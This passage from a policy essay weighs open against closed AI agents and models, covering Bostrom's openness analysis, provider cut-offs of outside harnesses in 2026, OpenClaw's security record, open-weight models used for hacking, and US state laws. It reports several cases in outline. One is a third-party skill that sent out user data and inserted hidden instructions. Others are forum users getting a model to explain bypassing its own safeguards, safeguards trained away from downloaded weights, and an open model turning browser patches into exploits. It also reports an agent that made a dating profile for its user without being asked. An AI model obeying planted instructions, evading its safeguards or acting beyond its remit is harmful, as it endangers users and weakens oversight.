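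Anyone who can change a fully open agent's behaviour can also remove its safeguards. Goertzel, who favours open development, points out that whoever holds a model's weights can train away its defensive behaviour. He also thinks an uncoordinated spread of opaque open-weight models would be less safe than a network with shared governance, like the one he is building.

### Bostrom's analysis

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines what would happen if AI developers published their code, algorithms and scientific ideas as promptly as they could. Bostrom expected the near-term effects to be mostly good, because more people could use existing methods at little cost. The long-term effects depend on the control problem, which is how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how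 to get those who control it to use it for the common good.

Openness makes the control problem harder by narrowing the leader's margin. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. Bostrom imagines a safety method that needs six more months of work after the rest of the system is working. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a three-month lead has to either skip it or let a less careful rival overtake it. A large lead could also let a developer accept, for a while, a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, but in a close race that developer would lose its place.

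More competitors also make a reckless decision more likely. If each team has a 5% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 23% with five independent teams and 92% with 50. A thousand small teams have an advantage in the search for a robust design for the same reason. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* gives the example of a careful Dr. Good, who publishes the principles of AI but waits to build it. Dr. Amoral then downloads them and switches the system on, so the most careless person sets the pace for everyone.

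Bostrom also gives reasons to favour openness. It makes it less likely that one developer will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, so more people's preferences may shape the future. Outsiders can improve safety work, because a team can fool itself about its system's safety more easily than about its capability. Developers who expect to share in the results even if they lose the race have less reason to rush. But a firm that can stop publishing whenever it likes has not committed to sharing anything, and Meta's and Alibaba's recent decisions to keep leading models closed show how easily a firm can stop.

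Sharing methods widely may not spread power evenly. If computing power is the main limit on progress, openness gives more influence to governments and companies that are already rich. If only one key idea is missing, a small group could add it to everyone else's published work and take the lead. Today's best models are expensive to train, so the first case seems closer to the present situation.

Bostrom doubts that many AIs with different owners would keep one another in check, as some people hope. AIs built from the same published design may share a flaw, and nothing guarantees that a balance between them would last or serve human interests. He also worries about technologies that favour attackers, such as a cheap engineered microbe with no cheap defence. The more independent groups that could release such a microbe, the harder it is to prevent its release. He tentatively concludes that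 openness about code and science probably increases the risk of catastrophe in the final stages of the race, while openness about safety methods, goals and plans is welcome.

How much this counts against open weights depends on who the leader's closest rivals are. Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind in general ability, so they would catch up if every closed developer paused for six months. But if only one closed developer paused, its closed rivals would overtake it first, because no firm leads on every kind of work. Stopping open-weight releases would give a cautious leader little extra time unless the other closed firms agreed to slow down too.

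### The case against concentrated control

A provider that can stop a dangerous agent can also stop or redirect agents that have done nothing wrong. As people hand more of their shopping, correspondence and work to an agent, its provider gains influence over these activities. FitzGerald expects providers to favour their own products (self-preferencing). Google received a €2.4 billion fine for burying rival shopping services in its search results. A search page shows some alternatives, whereas an agent often makes one recommendation and gives little sign of how it chose. An ordinary user sees only one answer, but a regulator could test for bias by sending the same request many times from different accounts.

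The agent also learns its user's habits, and the firm that owns it can use that knowledge for advertising. FitzGerald notes that OpenAI has already put advertisements in ChatGPT. Users who switch agents must teach the new one everything again, so he wants a legal right to export memories, conversations and files in a form people can read. This right would help users of closed systems without requiring firms to publish their weights.

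The most serious version of the argument concerns political power. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people reasonably feared letting a few people create AGI and choose its values. Elon Musk had similarly argued, when he helped found OpenAI, that the best protection against misuse was to give as many people as possible access to AI. A government or company that wants to abuse its power today needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse, resign or talk to the press. A firm with hundreds of thousands of capable agents would need far fewer people. If outsiders had only much weaker agents, they might not be able to find out what the firm was doing, let alone resist it. Even a firm with good intentions could be bought, infiltrated or taken over by its government, and whoever gained control of the firm would also gain control of its agents.

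In *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?*, Battelle (2026) doubts that openness will last long enough to prevent this. He argues that home computers, web browsers and social networks all began with enthusiasts and ended up under the control of a few corporations, and he sees Steinberger's move to OpenAI as the start of the same process. OpenClaw's history since then is more encouraging, as its licence still lets anyone copy the code and hundreds of new contributors joined after Steinberger left. But a copied harness still needs a model, and most of the best models each have a single owner.

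### The cut-offs of 2026

Disputes over outside harnesses show how providers use their control in ordinary business.

| 2026 | What the provider did | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic blocked harnesses that posed as Claude Code to use its subscriptions | Pay for Claude by the token, or use another model |
| February | Google barred OpenClaw users from connecting through Antigravity, its coding platform | Use another model |
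| April | Anthropic announced that subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw | Buy extra usage, pay by the token, or use another model |
| June | Anthropic paused a later change to its subscriptions | Use outside apps within their subscription limits |

In January some of Anthropic's automatic filters banned accounts by mistake, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. The company restored them. Google's action affected some people more widely. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users* describes complaints from users who had lost access to their Google accounts, which many people also need for email. Google said the extra traffic had overwhelmed the service for other customers. It kept the ban but promised clear steps for restoring accounts, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

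Anthropic's April decision mostly affected the price. A subscription charges a flat fee on the assumption that people take breaks, but an agent can send requests all day. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) puts the increase at up to 50 times some users' previous monthly cost. The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026) quotes Steinberger accusing Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features and then locking out open source. By then he worked for Anthropic's main competitor. Cherny replied that the limits were an engineering matter, and he had contributed code to OpenClaw that made it cheaper to run with Claude. Anthropic may have had both motives, since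 a firm short of computing power would serve its own products first.

The rule has since changed. In May, Anthropic announced monthly credits of $20 to $200, depending on the plan, for agents running outside Claude Code, according to the blog post *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. It paused them on 15 June, the day they were due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) said that outside apps still drew on subscription limits. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still forbids outside developers to route their users' requests through subscription logins. A policy in force since 12 November also bans reselling subscriptions through proxies. According to *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026), the company can slow, suspend or end service for anyone who breaks its rules, including businesses that pay by the token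 or reach Claude through a cloud provider.

These cases show how little say users have. A small business that built its work around OpenClaw and a Claude subscription saw the terms change repeatedly within six months, and could only pay more or accept a different model. The cases don't show a firm shutting out open harnesses altogether. Users could still pay for Claude by the token throughout, and The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) notes that OpenAI and several Chinese companies continued to support OpenClaw.

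### A government using the provider's control

A state can use a provider's control over its models for its own purposes. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the order as part of what is in practice a licensing system, although the government's official framework is voluntary.

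One order to one company was enough to withdraw two frontier models, which is reassuring for someone worried about dangerous agents. But it should worry a hospital or company that depended on those models and had done nothing wrong, particularly one outside the United States with no vote there. A government with worse motives could use the same method against a critic or a rival country.

An order like this could not have recalled open weights. The government could have told American hosting companies to stop serving the model, but people with private copies could have kept using it. A state that wants to control an open-weight model therefore has to act before release. In October, China proposed export controls that would do this for some uses. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating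 malware and restrict tools that find software flaws.

### OpenClaw's security record

Open harnesses have also caused problems. Cisco's security researchers tested a third-party OpenClaw skill and found that it sent the user's data elsewhere and inserted hidden instructions without the user's knowledge. They also found that the project's skill library had inadequate safeguards against malicious submissions. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the program was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line.

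Agents can go wrong in ordinary use, without an attacker. A computer science student, Jack Luo, told his agent to explore its abilities and join some sites made for agents. He later found that it had created a dating profile for him and was screening matches. He said the profile did not reflect him accurately.

OpenClaw 2.0 made installation easier in August but kept several weak defaults. Easier installation attracts the users least able to fix such settings. *The Register* found that the software stored passwords and access keys unencrypted and left the sandbox that isolates untrusted code off by default. Its new shared sessions also lacked firm boundaries between users' files and networks.

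In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing leaks and unauthorised deletion of data. Several local governments meanwhile announced support for businesses based on it. The national rules could control what officials ran on office computers, but no authority could withdraw OpenClaw itself.

The best defense of openness is that it let outsiders find and repair these faults. Cisco didn't need permission to test a skill. NVIDIA added a security layer in NemoClaw, and NanoClaw runs its agents in isolated containers by design. A closed assistant may have equally bad faults that only its owner can see. But a safer version protects only the people who choose it, and OpenClaw's own defaults stayed weak for months after the first warnings.

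### Open weights in attackers' hands

Models are harder to inspect than harnesses. A programmer can read a harness line by line, but a model's weights are a long list of numbers. The model's training data may also be secret, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes. Researchers can test a downloaded model as often as they like, without its owner's permission and without the model changing between tests. This is an advantage over a closed service, but they may still miss a fault that appears only in rare situations.

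Attackers get the same freedom. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. Some had persuaded the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. These discussions are evidence of interest, but they provide little evidence of how many attacks followed. NIST, the US standards agency, published tests by the British and American AI institutes in which Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work. Kimi K3 was also less capable than the leading American models. It reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best of those models reached step 28.5.

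More worryingly, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks before the update shipped. Open-source projects often publish a fix before every user has received it, and the fix can reveal the original flaw. GLM-5.3 produced attacks this way for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Firefox's open code and the model's open weights both contributed. A closed model might have been able to do the same, but its provider would have had a chance to notice and refuse.

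The same kind of ability helps defenders. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla used a closed model to find and repair faults in Firefox's open code. Mozilla credits both better models and better ways of directing them and filtering their reports. Moonshot argues that open weights let many more organisations check their own software, including old, unmaintained systems. But a defender must find the fault, repair it and get the repair to users, while an attacker needs only one fault that somebody hasn't fixed. Cheaper AI therefore helps defenders most when they can also deliver updates faster.

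To make the open release of GLM-5.3 safer, Z.ai delayed the weights by two weeks in August and gave selected security firms early access, after the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave defenders a short head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the lasting rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for such work.

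Moonshot instead kept cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, saying it did not want its open weights to advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This safeguard should last longer than training a model to refuse, because getting past a refusal doesn't help a user if the model never learned the skill. Someone with suitable data and enough chips could still train the model in the missing skills. The model also kept its general coding ability, which probably explains why its score on Moonshot's cyber test fell by only about ten points.

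### Whom the new laws reach

American state laws mostly put duties on the companies that train the largest models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the two main laws, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish frameworks and protect whistleblowers, and gives them 15 days to report incidents.

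Publishing weights does not exempt a company, so both laws can apply to a large company such as Amazon for its open-weight models. Smaller open-weight developers may avoid the main duties. SB 53 uses the same revenue limit for its strictest rules and defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. By Epoch AI's estimate, Kimi K2.5 used about a seventeenth of that. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, so at six operations per weight it would exceed that limit only after about 160 trillion tokens of training. Even if a Chinese developer exceeded both limits, a state might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

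The laws also don't cover most of the people who turn a model into an agent. The OpenClaw Foundation writes a harness but trains no frontier model. Neither do people who write skills, most hosting companies, or a user who downloads weights and trains the safeguards away on rented chips. If an agent belongs to a network of many small operators, perhaps none of them is large enough to be covered. Other laws, including hacking laws, still apply to these people, but no one has to publish a safety plan for the finished agent.

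Anthropic could notice and report the 2025 hacking campaign because the requests passed through its servers. If attackers used a downloaded model for a similar attack, the model's developer would not see the requests and might first learn of it from the news.
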